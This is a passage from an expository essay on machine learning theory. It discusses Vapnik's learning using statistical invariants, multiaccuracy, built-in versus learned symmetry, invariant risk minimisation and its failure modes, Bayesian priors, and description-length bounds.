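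The comparison also changes both the loss and the invariants at once. Three small illustrations in the slides show their effects separately. In the first, the error of the estimate was 0.376 with neither the V-matrix nor invariants, 0.217 with invariants alone, 0.143 with the V-matrix alone and 0.102 with both. In the third, most of the gain came from the V-matrix, which gave an error of 0.069 alone and 0.061 with invariants added.

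The digit experiments set V = I, so they test the invariants alone. Vapnik trained networks on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 100 images of each digit.

| Predicates | Error without them | Error with them |
|---|---|---|
| The constant 1 | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| One cosine coefficient | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Sixteen cosine coefficients | 3.4% | 2.8% |

The largest gain, 0.6 points, is about 60 of the usual 10,000 test images, more than the choice of test images would easily explain. However, the error of the network without predicates varied between 3.1 and 3.4 per cent across experiments, and the slides do not report repeated runs with different training images or starting weights. The largest gain is only twice that spread, and the gains of 0.1 and 0.2 points could be chance.

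### Tests by others

The granularity paper, from Hainan University, tests the V-matrix more cleanly because it compares a V-matrix machine with a least-squares machine that differs only in using V = I. With linear functions, the V-matrix machine was more accurate on eight of the twelve data sets that both could handle, less accurate on two and equal on two. No difference exceeded 0.7 points, while the reported spread on the smallest sets was two or three points. These results do not show the benefit seen in Vapnik's illustrations. With 17,887 cases, the V-matrix machine ran out of memory, because V has an entry for every pair of cases.

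The paper's own method avoids that problem by dividing the training cases into clusters and imposing one invariant in each. Its predicate measures how densely other inputs surround a case. The method had the best result on 11 of 13 data sets, though often by a tiny margin, such as 82.08 against 82.06 per cent on the set of 17,887 cases, where it trained in 0.2 seconds. On two sets all methods had the same accuracy, and training time decided the winner. The method also had an extra setting to tune, the number of clusters. With one cluster per case it becomes a weighted form of least squares, so with this setting chosen well, it should seldom be much less accurate than the least-squares machine.

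Liu, Fokoué and Krutz (2025) make the most direct criticism in *Learning Using Statistical Invariants*, where they report very limited empirical success for LUSI and try to explain it. They argue mainly that a function whose predictions are close to the labels nearly satisfies every invariant, whatever the predicates. Predicates therefore cannot reject a function that fits the training data, even if it generalises badly and is the kind of function that domain knowledge should exclude. For example, a learner that memorises its training cases and gets new ones wrong is admissible for any choice of predicates.

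The predicates also change the form of the kernel solution. When V = I and M is invertible, the coefficients equal (K + γM⁻¹)⁻¹Y, and the predicates change M⁻¹, and therefore the penalty, in only m directions. Their effect shrinks with γ. At γ = 0 the function fits every label and the predicates have no effect, which agrees with the count of effective parameters above.

Another of their objections is less convincing. They read the formula as ordinary regression with a modified kernel, so they call LUSI's use of the original kernel for prediction a bias. But the LUSI function minimises the criterion that Vapnik wrote down, and only fails to minimise a different one.

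Liu and colleagues found one good use for predicates, in unbalanced data. They trained a network on 5,000 gamma-ray events and 1,000 events of the other kind from MAGIC, tested it on 3,000 of each, and repeated the sampling five times. Their predicate increased the penalty for errors on the rarer kind. Weighting the loss directly has a similar effect and requires no theory of invariants. They conclude that LUSI may bring marginal improvements under specific conditions and often underperforms. MIT CSAIL's announcement of a talk by Vapnik, *Learning Using Statistical Invariants (Revision of Machine Learning Problem)*, is far more ambitious, presenting LUSI as a mathematical alternative to the deep learning "heuristic".

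### Maximum entropy

Statisticians have long used constraints of the same form. In the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, one fixes certain averages and chooses the distribution that otherwise adds as little information as possible. Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *A Maximum Entropy Copula Model for Mixed Data*, points out that Vapnik's predicates are what this tradition calls sufficient statistics and that his invariants are its moment constraints. Vapnik, however, minimises a squared error instead of maximising entropy.

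For classification, let pᵢ be the predicted probability of label 1 for case i, and maximise

−Σ [pᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] subject to Σ φₖ(xᵢ)pᵢ = Σ φₖ(xᵢ)yᵢ.

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier λₖ for each constraint, gives

ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = Σ λₖφₖ(xᵢ).

This is logistic regression with the predicates as its features. Vapnik's contrast between predicates and features therefore depends on which set of functions one considers. Each constraint removes functions from the set of all functions but adds a parameter to the family that contains the solution. Maximum entropy also keeps every prediction between 0 and 1, which Vapnik's quadratic solution does not. With predictions limited to that range, only the labels themselves satisfy the constraints for 1 and x in the four-case example, and logistic regression can approach them only by letting its weights grow without limit.

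### Multiaccuracy

Researchers on fairness in machine learning reached the same equalities around 2018, for a different purpose. Suppose a lender has 1,000 customers, 500 in each of two districts, and its model predicts 150 defaults in each district. If 100 people default in the first district and 200 in the second, the predicted total is right, so the invariant for φ = 1 holds. But the model overestimates defaults in the first district and underestimates them in the second, so the invariant fails for the predicate that is 1 in the first district and 0 in the second.

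Michael Kim, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou call a predictor multiaccurate for a collection C of functions if

|E[c(x)(f(x) − y)]| ≤ α for every c in C.

This is the LUSI condition with C as the set of predicates, except that it allows a tolerance α and concerns the average over the whole distribution instead of the training sample. Verifying it requires fresh cases. For 1,000 functions with values between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that about 8,500 cases are enough for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. If C is infinite, the check needs uniform convergence over C, so the capacity of C matters just as the capacity of F does in ERM.

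A simple procedure enforces the condition. It searches C for a function c whose average g = E[c(x)(f(x) − y)] exceeds α in absolute value, replaces f(x) with f(x) − g c(x), and repeats until no such function remains. Each correction changes the average squared error by −2g² + g²E[c(x)²]. Since c(x)² is at most 1, the error falls by at least g², which is more than α². The error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so the procedure stops after at most 1/α² corrections, or 400 for α = 0.05.

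A multiaccurate predictor can still be a poor classifier. A model that gives everybody in a district the district's average default rate satisfies the condition for both districts but cannot distinguish between customers in the same district. The condition ensures only that errors cancel within each group, and the same is true of an invariant in LUSI.

### Choosing the predicates

Vapnik considers the statistical part of learning theory finished, but leaves open how to choose the predicates, which he treats as a problem of intelligence. His model is the work of the folklorist Vladimir Propp, who in 1928 described 31 kinds of action from which one can build Russian folk tales. Vapnik expects that a similarly small number of predicates would describe images. He challenges researchers to find predicates that reach a test error of about 0.5 per cent on MNIST with 600 training images. Deep networks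 used 60,000 images to reach that error. His own best result was 2.8 per cent with 1,000 images.

Vapnik argues that because any function in the Hilbert space can serve as a predicate, there must be one or several "smart" predicates that lead to the optimal solution. This is part of his claim that learning does not need big data. Knowing that such predicates exist does not help anyone find them. One could construct them from the optimal solution, but that solution is what the learner is trying to find.

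Vapnik suggests looking for a region where the current estimate contradicts the data, as physicists look for observations that contradict a theory, and adding a predicate that equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside. For the Diabetes data set he picked a box in the plane of body mass index and glucose level, and the error fell from 22.73 to 22.07 per cent, a difference of one or two patients among 206. The multiaccuracy procedure automates this search. Mukhopadhyay's method, which also selects constraints by computer, calculates the sample moment of each candidate function, ranks the moments by size, and keeps those that add more to the sum of squares than a penalty taken from AIC or BIC. With 157 cases and the BIC penalty, a moment must be larger than about 0.18 to be kept.

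So the choice of predicates is partly statistical, although Vapnik's division of labour suggests otherwise. But these procedures choose from a collection that somebody fixed beforehand, such as boxes, districts or polynomials, and searching a larger collection is more likely to turn up a contradiction that is only noise. The collection of predicates therefore needs justifying, just as the function class did.

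The method can also lose useful knowledge through the way it uses a predicate. Vapnik suggests, among other predicates, the tangent distance, which measures how far apart two images are after allowing for small shifts, rotations and similar changes. Liu and colleagues consider two classes of images, each generated from one original. The distances to the two originals nearly solve the problem when used as features, because one can assign each image to the nearer original. Using them as predicates only requires that two weighted sums agree, and errors in opposite directions can cancel in those sums.

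### The principle of direct solution

LUSI is also in tension with Vapnik's earlier advice to solve the problem at hand directly, because it estimates probabilities in order to classify.

Vapnik cannot easily avoid this, because good classification rules usually don't satisfy the invariants that the probabilities satisfy. If the label 1 has probability 0.7 at every input, the best rule always answers 1. Over n examples, its answers sum to n while the labels sum to about 0.7n, so the rule fails the invariant for φ = 1. A learner that uses predicates therefore has to estimate f₀.

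The V-matrix method follows the principle in a narrower sense, because it estimates the conditional probability without first estimating the two densities whose ratio defines it. But estimating that probability can still take far more data than classification. Predicates would save data overall only if they reduced the amount needed by more than this difference. Vapnik's best evidence that they can is his comparison with a support vector machine on the Diabetes and MAGIC data sets.

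## Symmetry and stability across environments

Vapnik's invariants are averages over the training sample that the learned function must reproduce. For a classifier that estimates the probability of cancer from photographs of moles, the invariant for φ = 1 requires the predicted probabilities to add up to the number of cancers in the training sample. The word "invariant" has two other meanings in machine learning. A function is invariant under a transformation if transforming the input leaves its output unchanged, as when rotating a photograph never changes the classifier's answer. A predictor is invariant across environments if the same rule remains the best one when the data come from a different source, such as a hospital with a different camera.

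Having one of these properties does not guarantee the others. Vapnik uses predicates to include image transformations in his method. For each of six small transformations, such as a shift, a rotation or a stretch, the predicates measure how fast each pixel's brightness changes as the transformation begins. A function that reproduces every training label satisfies the invariants built from these or any other predicates, but it may still change its answer when the image is rotated.

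### Weight sharing as a smaller class

A more direct method is to remove from the function class every function that lacks the symmetry. Convolutional networks come close to this for shifts of an image. Suppose the input is a strip of six pixels, from which a layer computes four numbers. If every output can use every pixel, the layer has 6 × 4 = 24 weights. If each output uses only three neighbouring pixels, 12 weights remain. If all four outputs must also use the same three weights a, b and c, only 3 remain:

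output j = a xⱼ + b xⱼ₊₁ + c xⱼ₊₂, for j = 1, …, 4.

Every such convolutional layer is also one of the 24-weight layers, with 12 weights set to zero and 9 equalities among the rest, so convolution removes functions from the set and adds none.

The VC dimension falls too. Suppose a rule answers 1 when the sum of the four outputs exceeds a threshold. The rule depends on the pixels only through x₁ + … + x₄, x₂ + … + x₅ and x₃ + … + x₆, so it is a linear rule in three coordinates and the class has VC dimension 4, compared with 7 for linear rules on all six pixels.

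If only pixel 3 is lit, with brightness 1, the outputs are (c, b, a, 0). If only pixel 4 is lit, they are (0, c, b, a). The output shifts along with the input, a property called equivariance. The outputs add up to a + b + c in both cases, a property called invariance. Both properties fail at the edges of the strip, because part of the pattern falls outside.

LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, used this design because a feature that matters in one part of an image probably matters in others, and because its exact position matters little. Their first layer had 19,968 connections but only 1,068 free parameters, made up of 12 sets of 25 shared weights and a separate threshold for each of the 768 units. The whole network had 64,660 connections and 9,760 free parameters. They argued that the constraints greatly reduced the VC dimension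 and therefore the amount of training data needed.

After training on 7,291 digits from American envelopes, the convolutional network misclassified 5.0 per cent of 2,007 test digits. A fully connected network with one hidden layer and 10,690 weights, nearly as few as the convolutional network, misclassified 8.1 per cent. The number of parameters therefore does not explain the difference. The functions that the parameters can express matter too. The networks also differed in depth, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight sharing.

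LeCun and colleagues cited Baum and Haussler (1989) for the link between VC dimension and the amount of data needed. Baum and Haussler found that a network of threshold units with W weights needs roughly W/ε examples to reach an error of ε, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For 9,760 weights and an error of 5 per cent, this gives about 195,000 examples, 27 times as many as LeCun and colleagues had, so VC theory suggested a good design but did not predict how well it would work.

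### How much data a known symmetry saves

If f(x) stays the same under a transformation, a label observed at x also gives information about the transformed input. This symmetry leaves fewer functions to choose from. On a circle, for example, one can build any reasonable function of the angle θ from the waves sin(jθ) and cos(jθ). If the function must be unchanged by a left-right reflection, only the sines with odd j and the cosines with even j remain, so the learner has half as many coefficients to estimate from the same data.

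Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, turned this counting argument into a theorem about kernel ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus a multiple of ‖f‖². In its simplest form, it has these conditions:

- the inputs are spread evenly over a smooth, closed surface of dimension k and volume V;
- the noise in the labels averages zero at every input and has variance at most σ²;
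- every transformation in a group G leaves the true function exactly unchanged;
- the true function has s square-integrable derivatives, with s > k/2;
- the kernel has the same symmetry as the true function.

If G is finite and has |G| elements, the average excess risk is at most of order

(σ²V / (|G| n))^(s/(s + k/2)).

Since |G| and n appear only as a product, n cases with the symmetry give the same rate as n|G| cases without it. No learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all functions that meet the conditions. Infinite groups can also lower the dimension k. If the label of a set of m points in space does not depend on the set's position or orientation, k falls from 3m to 3m − 6.

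A 16 × 16 pixel image can be shifted in 256 ways if pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other. If none of these shifts changes the label, 1,000 images count as 256,000 in the bound on the excess risk. Since s > k/2, the exponent lies between 1/2 and 1, so the bound falls by a factor of between 16 and 256.

The smoothness condition is demanding, because for 256 pixels it requires more than 128 derivatives. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, obtained the same factor |G| for inputs spread evenly over a sphere and groups that permute the coordinates. Their theorem also assumes exact invariance and limited noise, but it can cover rougher functions. If the function is known only to have a bounded slope, the bound falls like n^(−2/(k+2)). With k = 256, multiplying the data by 256 then lowers the bound by only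 about 4 per cent, so the symmetry helps very little here, even though it is equivalent to just as many extra examples as before.

The full factor also appears only for large samples. A larger share of the simple functions that a learner can estimate from little data are already invariant, so requiring invariance rules out fewer of them. In simulations with 12 coordinates, Bietti and colleagues compared shifts within blocks of two coordinates, a group of 64 transformations, with shifts within blocks of six, a group of 36. The larger group began to help only at larger sample sizes.

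### When the symmetry holds only roughly

A wrong symmetry adds to the approximation error. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a classifier that is invariant under all rotations must give both the same label. If the ten digits are equally common and every 9 is exactly an inverted 6, the classifier's error is at least 10 per cent.

Orientation can be informative even when the labels respect the symmetry, because some orientations may be more common in the data than others. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that gradient descent on an equivariant network, with a loss that respects the symmetry, takes the same steps however each training example is oriented. The network therefore learns nothing from the fact that most photographs are upright.

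Bietti and colleagues extended their theorem to functions that vary only slowly under small transformations. They average the kernel over a limited set of transformations instead of a group, such as shifts by a few pixels, optionally giving larger shifts smaller weights. This still reduces the data needed, though by a smaller guaranteed factor than for a group of the same size. Small local rearrangements of pixels can still reduce it more than exact shifts do, because the number of rearrangements grows exponentially with the number of pixels, while the number of shifts grows only linearly.

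The learner can also be allowed to depart from the symmetry at a cost. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, write each layer's weights as A + B, where A must be equivariant and B is free, and penalise the two by

‖A‖²/2σ_A² + ‖B‖²/2σ_B², with σ_A larger than σ_B.

Suppose σ_A² = 100 and σ_B² = 1. A change of size 3 that respects the symmetry can be shared between A and B, with a penalty of 9/202 ≈ 0.045. A change of the same size that breaks the symmetry must come from B alone, with a penalty of 9/2 = 4.5. The layer therefore breaks the symmetry only where the improvement in fit outweighs the larger penalty.

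They tested convolution as a soft constraint on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The test error was 37.6 per cent for an unconstrained network, 12.0 per cent for a convolutional one and 12.6 per cent for the soft version. They also arranged four tables of data as images, for which convolution made no sense. On three of the four, the average error of the soft version lay between those of the other two networks, although the differences were often within the spread across ten runs. In simulations of physical systems, the soft version matched the constrained network when the symmetry was exact and the unconstrained network when it was wrong. It did better than both when the symmetry was approximate, for example when wind acted on a pendulum.

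### Symmetry learned from data

Another approach, data augmentation, keeps the whole class and adds transformed copies of the training cases. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, relies on data augmentation, whereas AlphaFold 2 had equivariance built in.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) points out that a trained Transformer for images can be more equivariant under shifts than a convolutional network. In a Transformer, every part of the input can influence every other part, so its architecture doesn't enforce this symmetry. Convolutional networks lose some of their equivariance when they reduce the resolution of an image. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that more data, larger models and better training raised equivariance more than an architectural correction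 for this loss did. However, the networks were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap grew for unusual images.

Built-in symmetry still helps when data are scarce. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) compared an equivariant Transformer with an ordinary one given the same amount of computation. The equivariant one did better, and its advantage was larger on smaller training sets. Data augmentation made the ordinary Transformer equally data-efficient, but only after thousands of passes over the training data.

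How easily a network learns a symmetry from examples also depends on the symmetry. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained a small Transformer to classify shapes given as sets of points in space. It learned to ignore shifts and changes of scale from a few transformed copies of each shape. Rotations took more copies, combinations of these transformations were harder still, and distortions that change angles were the hardest. Part of the reason is that a Transformer compares two points x and x′ using a score xᵀBx′, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, the score is proportional to the scalar product, which stays the same when both points are rotated together. The trained network's scores hardly changed when the researchers rotated the shapes.

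Augmentation usually gives approximate symmetry. In the small experiments of *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), augmentation raised the task score of a network without built-in symmetry to that of an equivariant one, but never made the network exactly symmetric. When the training data covered only some of the rotations, scaling up closed neither the gap in task score nor the gap in symmetry. Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, derive conditions under which augmentation gives exact equivariance in networks that learn a probability distribution over their weights. They say researchers still debate whether to build in a symmetry or learn it.

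### When the data source changes

Symmetry helps with changes that a researcher can write down as transformations. Other changes, such as a new hospital or a new group of customers, alter the distribution in ways no one has specified. The i.i.d. assumption then fails, and risk can no longer be defined as an average over one distribution. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* notes that such a shift is a threat even when the assumption is reasonable for the training data.

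Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou and colleagues built a simple example from handwritten digits in 2019. They labelled each digit by whether it was below 5, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a rule that classifies the shapes perfectly is right 75 per cent of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green to match its label, but the colour matched more often in some sources than in others.

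| Rule | Accuracy, source 1 | Accuracy, source 2 | Accuracy, new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Over the two training sources combined, the colour rule has a risk of 0.15, and no rule based on these two cues does better. ERM therefore chooses it, and more data from the same sources only makes this choice more certain. The VC bound still holds, but it limits the risk on the mixture of sources 1 and 2, not on the new source. In the experiment, a network trained by ERM correctly classified 87.4 per cent of its training cases and 17.1 per cent of cases from the new source.

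### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed using the differences between training sources. Let R_e be the risk in source e. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the function into a representation Φ, which extracts something from the input, and a predictor w, which turns it into an answer. It then solves

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must minimise R_e(v∘Φ) over all predictors v, for every training source e.

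The constraint requires one predictor to be the best for every source. If Φ extracts the colour, the best predicted probability of the label that matches it is 0.8 in source 1 and 0.9 in source 2, so no single w qualifies. If Φ extracts the shape, the best probability is 0.75 in both. The constraint therefore rules out colour. The constraint needs a loss that depends on predicted probabilities, because with 0-1 loss, always predicting the label that matches the colour is the best use of colour in both sources.

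Checking this constraint means solving one minimisation inside another, which is slow. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w as multiplication by 1 and minimises

Σ [R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(wf)/dw at w = 1)²].

The second term is zero if rescaling f slightly would not lower the risk in that source. IRMv1 correctly classified 66.9 per cent of the coloured digits from the new source, not far below the 75 per cent that is the best possible using shape alone.

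### Why it can fail

Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski proved in 2021 that, in a linear model, IRM can rely on misleading cues unless there are more training sources than such cues. A similar failure can occur with two misleading cues whose errors are independent. Suppose one is right 80 per cent of the time in source 1 and 90 per cent in source 2, and the other has these figures reversed. In both sources, both cues are right in 72 per cent of cases, both are wrong in 2 per cent, and they disagree in the rest. A representation that counts how many cues point to each label is therefore equally reliable in both sources, so IRM accepts it. The predictor fails if both cues reverse in a third source.

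For nonlinear functions they found a more general problem. A function can follow the stable cue on inputs like those in the training sources and the misleading cue everywhere else. Such a function almost satisfies the constraint but does no better than ERM on sufficiently different data.

Pritish Kamath and colleagues showed in the same year that IRMv1 can fail where the full constraint would not. In an example of the kind they used, the label y, the shape s and the colour c each equal −1 or +1, the shape matches the label 90 per cent of the time, and the loss is squared error. Consider the function f = 0.625s + 0.331c. If the colour matches the label with probability q, independently of the shape's errors, the averages of f² and of fy both equal 0.5 + 0.331(2q − 1). The IRMv1 penalty is zero exactly when these averages are equal, so it is zero for every q. The average risk of f in the two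 training sources is 0.27, compared with 0.36 for the best function of the shape alone, so f has the lower IRMv1 objective however large λ is. In the new source, where q = 0.1, the risk of f rises to 0.76. The sign of f still agrees with the shape, so only the predicted values are worse here, but Kamath and colleagues also found cases in which IRMv1 did worse than ERM.

### Plain ERM as the standard of comparison

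In 2020 two of IRM's inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, published DomainBed, a large test covering seven collections of images, each drawn from several sources. A method trains on all the sources but one and is tested on the one left out. When they tuned every method with equal care, using only data from the training sources, ERM averaged 66.6 per cent accuracy and IRM 65.4 per cent. No method beat ERM by more than one point.

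On the coloured digits, ERM and IRM both scored about 52 per cent, averaged over the choice of test source. When the researchers used data from the test source for tuning, IRM rose to about 68 per cent and ERM to about 58. IRM's advantage therefore depended on information that someone facing a new source does not have. Tuning on the training sources favours a small λ, because colour predicts well there.

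DomainBed does not show that ERM is safe. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many popular benchmarks of this kind contain no misleading cue that reverses in a harmful way. On these benchmarks, models that do better on the training sources also tend to do better on the new source, which favours ERM. The coloured digits contain such a reversal, and ERM fails on them.

Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson found in 2022 that networks trained by ERM often learn both the stable cue and the misleading one, but give the misleading one too much weight in their last layer. Retraining only that layer, on a small set of cases in which the misleading cue no longer predicts the label, matched or beat more elaborate methods on standard tests of misleading cues. Collecting such a set requires knowing which cue is misleading or having some data in which it fails. No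 method yet reliably finds the stable cue from a few training sources without such information.

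## Priors in place of hard limits

The soft version of convolution kept every function that a fully connected network can express and only gave a larger penalty to those that break the symmetry. Wilson calls such a preference among the functions of a flexible class a soft inductive bias. A restriction instead removes functions from the class F, and no amount of data can bring them back. Wilson argues that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because a class should contain any solution that could describe the data.

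For example, let F contain all cubic polynomials w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + w₃x³. Among those that pass through every training point, the learner picks the one with the smallest penalty Σ 10ʲwⱼ². Suppose there are three training points, at x = −1, 0 and 1, all on the line y = x. The functions x and x³ both fit, with penalties of 10 and 1,000. The fit with the smallest penalty is roughly 0.99x + 0.01x³, which is almost the line y = x. If a fourth point is added at (2, 8), the only cubic that fits is x³, so the learner switches to it, which a learner restricted to straight lines could not do.

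Wilson compared a polynomial of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with a penalty that grows with the order of the coefficient. He trained them on data from three functions of varying complexity, using training sets of different sizes and 100 fits for each setting. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the other two on all three problems at every sample size. The experiment is a demonstration on one-dimensional problems, and the penalty suits targets that low-order terms describe well. It would hurt the fit if the target were a single term of degree 15 and data were scarce.

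### Bayesian prediction

A prior states a preference in numbers. It gives each function f in F a weight P(f) before anyone sees the data, and the weights sum to at most one. Bayesian prediction also needs a model of the noise, from which one can calculate how probable the observed labels would be if f were the true function. Bayes's theorem multiplies P(f) by this probability and rescales the products so that they sum to one. The results are the posterior weights. To classify a new case, the learner averages the predictions of all the functions using these weights. (The Bayes rule, the best possible classifier, is a different thing.)

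If each label in the worked example at the start disagrees with the true rule with probability 0.2, each additional training error divides a rule's weight by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The table shows, for two priors, the posterior weights of the four threshold rules after the ten cases. One prior gives the rules equal weight, and the other gives 0.7 to the rule 0, 1, 1 and 0.1 to each of the others.

| Answers at x = 1, 2, 3 | Training errors | Posterior, equal prior | Posterior, unequal prior |
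|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.762 | 0.356 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 0.048 | 0.022 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.190 | 0.622 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

With the equal prior, the learner answers 0 everywhere, as ERM does. With the unequal prior, rules that answer 1 at x = 2 hold 62 per cent of the weight, and those that answer 1 at x = 3 hold 64 per cent. The learner therefore answers 0, 1, 1, which is the best threshold rule.

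Bayesian prediction is optimal on average if the prior is right. Suppose the true function is drawn from the prior P and the noise follows the model. The posterior then gives the correct probability of each label at a new input, given the sample, and predicting the more likely label minimizes the probability of error. Since this holds for every sample and every input, no learner has a lower risk on average over functions drawn from P. Vapnik (1999) notes in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* that for squared loss the optimal prediction is the posterior average of the functions, though it can seldom be calculated exactly.

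Vapnik's bounds involve no average over functions and hold for every function in the class under any data distribution. The Bayesian guarantee can be much stronger on average but does not cover each function separately. If the prior gives one rule 0.99 and another 0.01, and the second is true, the learner starts out following the wrong rule. With noise of 0.2, each case on which the rules disagree changes the odds by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The learner switches once these cases favour the true rule by a margin of four, because 4⁴ = 256 exceeds the initial odds of 99 to 1.

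### Vapnik's objection

Vapnik objects that the Bayesian approach requires strong prior knowledge. The learning machine's set of functions must coincide with the set of problems it may have to solve, and the prior must be known. If someone approximates a curve with polynomials and the true curve is not a polynomial, each polynomial has zero probability of being the true curve, so every posterior weight should also be zero. The worked example has the same defect, because no threshold rule is the Bayes rule there and the noise differs between the three inputs.

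He considers an inaccurate prior a smaller problem than a class that lacks the true function, because the prior's influence fades as cases accumulate. Structural risk minimization (SRM), by comparison, needs only an ordering of the functions by expected usefulness.

Bayesians reply that their method also works when the true function is not in the class. Vapnik explains this by saying that a person who chooses a prior is controlling capacity by hand, whereas SRM applies one formal rule at every sample size. The contrast is smaller than he suggests, because a person also has to choose SRM's classes and divide δ among them.

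Another reply is to make F so large that the objection rarely applies. A Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel gives nonzero probability to every neighbourhood of every continuous function on a closed and bounded region. Wilson similarly defends flexible classes because they honestly express the belief that real data have complicated structure. However, a larger F does not correct a wrong model of the noise.

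A Bayesian can also treat P(f) as a weight instead of the probability that f is exactly true. Bayes's theorem depends only on the ratios between weights, so it can rank polynomials even if none of them is true. But the proof that the method is optimal on average no longer applies, and the ranking needs some other justification.

### A norm penalty as a prior and as a structure

Suppose the learner uses only the function with the largest posterior weight, and the noise is normally distributed with variance σ². Taking logarithms, Vapnik shows that this function minimises

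(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (2σ²/n) ln(1/P(f)).

This is the empirical risk plus a penalty for functions with small prior weight. If f is linear with weights w, and the prior for each weight is normal with mean 0 and variance s², the penalty is λ‖w‖² plus a constant, where λ = σ²/(ns²). For σ² = 1 and s² = 0.1, λ is 0.1 with 100 cases and 0.001 with 10,000.

Weight decay minimises the empirical risk plus a penalty λ‖w‖², and this searches an SRM structure. Let f_λ be the function that minimises the penalised sum, and let c be its squared norm. No function with a squared norm of at most c can have a smaller empirical risk, because its sum would then be smaller too. So f_λ is also the result of ERM in the class of functions with ‖w‖² ≤ c. For example, if the empirical risk is (1 − w)² and λ = 0.25, the sum is smallest at w = 0.8, which also minimises the empirical risk among weights with w² ≤ 0.64.

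The two interpretations differ in how the strength of the penalty is set. A Bayesian calculates λ from the noise and the prior, while someone using SRM chooses c using a bound that holds for every distribution. von Luxburg and Schölkopf find a penalty on a single function easier to grasp than the capacity of a class.

How the prior treats different weights matters more than the number of weights. Wilson discusses a textbook example that compares polynomials by marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. When the prior gives every coefficient the same variance, this criterion favours a polynomial of intermediate degree. High-degree polynomials score badly because, with large high-order coefficients, they rarely produce data like those observed. If the variance shrinks with the order of the coefficient, the criterion can favour a polynomial of any degree.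 Wilson considers SRM a narrower kind of soft bias, since people typically use it to limit capacity and not to make arbitrarily flexible classes usable.

### A bound for weighted functions

A prior can also give a guarantee that does not depend on its being right. The proof changes one step in the argument for finite classes, which gave every function an equal share of δ. Let F be a class whose functions can be listed, possibly without end, and give f the share δP(f). By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that R(f) exceeds R_emp(f) by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δP(f) and solving for t gives each function its own limit. By the union bound, the probability that any function exceeds its limit is at most Σ δP(f), which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

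R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + √((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

When N functions each have weight 1/N, this becomes the bound for a finite class. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* treats the rule that minimises the weighted bound as a form of SRM in which every class contains a single function.

A code that describes each function in bits can supply the weights. If no description is the beginning of another, the weights P(f) = 2^(−length) sum to at most one, and ln(1/P(f)) is the length times ln 2. To meet this condition, an ordinary file needs a marker for where it ends, and the marker adds about 26 bits to a file of 8,000 bits. The table shows the bound on the gap between risk and empirical risk for n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05.

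| Length of description | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 800 bits | 0.017 |
| 8,000 bits | 0.053 |
| 80,000 bits | 0.17 |
| 800,000 bits | 0.53 |
| 32,000,000 bits | 3.3 |

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each takes 32 million bits to store, so the bound is vacuous unless someone can compress the network. For two labels, the bound on the gap falls below one half only if the description is shorter than about 0.72 bits per training case. The labels take one bit per case, so a function with a longer description could store most of them.

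The proof uses the prior only to divide up δ. It does not assume that nature draws functions from P or that the best function has a large weight. Wilson stresses that the training algorithm need not use the prior. A poor prior makes the bound loose but not false. The learner only has to choose P before seeing the sample, as with the classes in SRM.

### Description length

The minimum description length (MDL) principle turns the code into a learning rule. Imagine sending the training labels to somebody who already has the inputs. One can send a function and then the positions of its errors. The rule is to choose the function that minimises the total number of bits,

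log₂(1/P(f)) + log₂ C(n, k),

where k is the number of training errors and C(n, k) is the number of ways to place them. With 1,000 cases, a function of 100 bits with 20 errors costs 100 + 138 = 238 bits, so MDL prefers it to a function of 300 bits without errors.

Vapnik proved a guarantee for this approach. Suppose that the list of functions and their codes is fixed in advance, and that a function compresses the n labels to Kn bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, its risk is less than

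2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)/n).

If a million labels are compressed to 100,000 bits, the risk is below 0.14. Vapnik remarked that the bound needs hardly any information beyond K, not even the number of training errors. He thought the theorem justified MDL but considered MDL no better than SRM, because he had obtained the theorem by loosening the bound for SRM.

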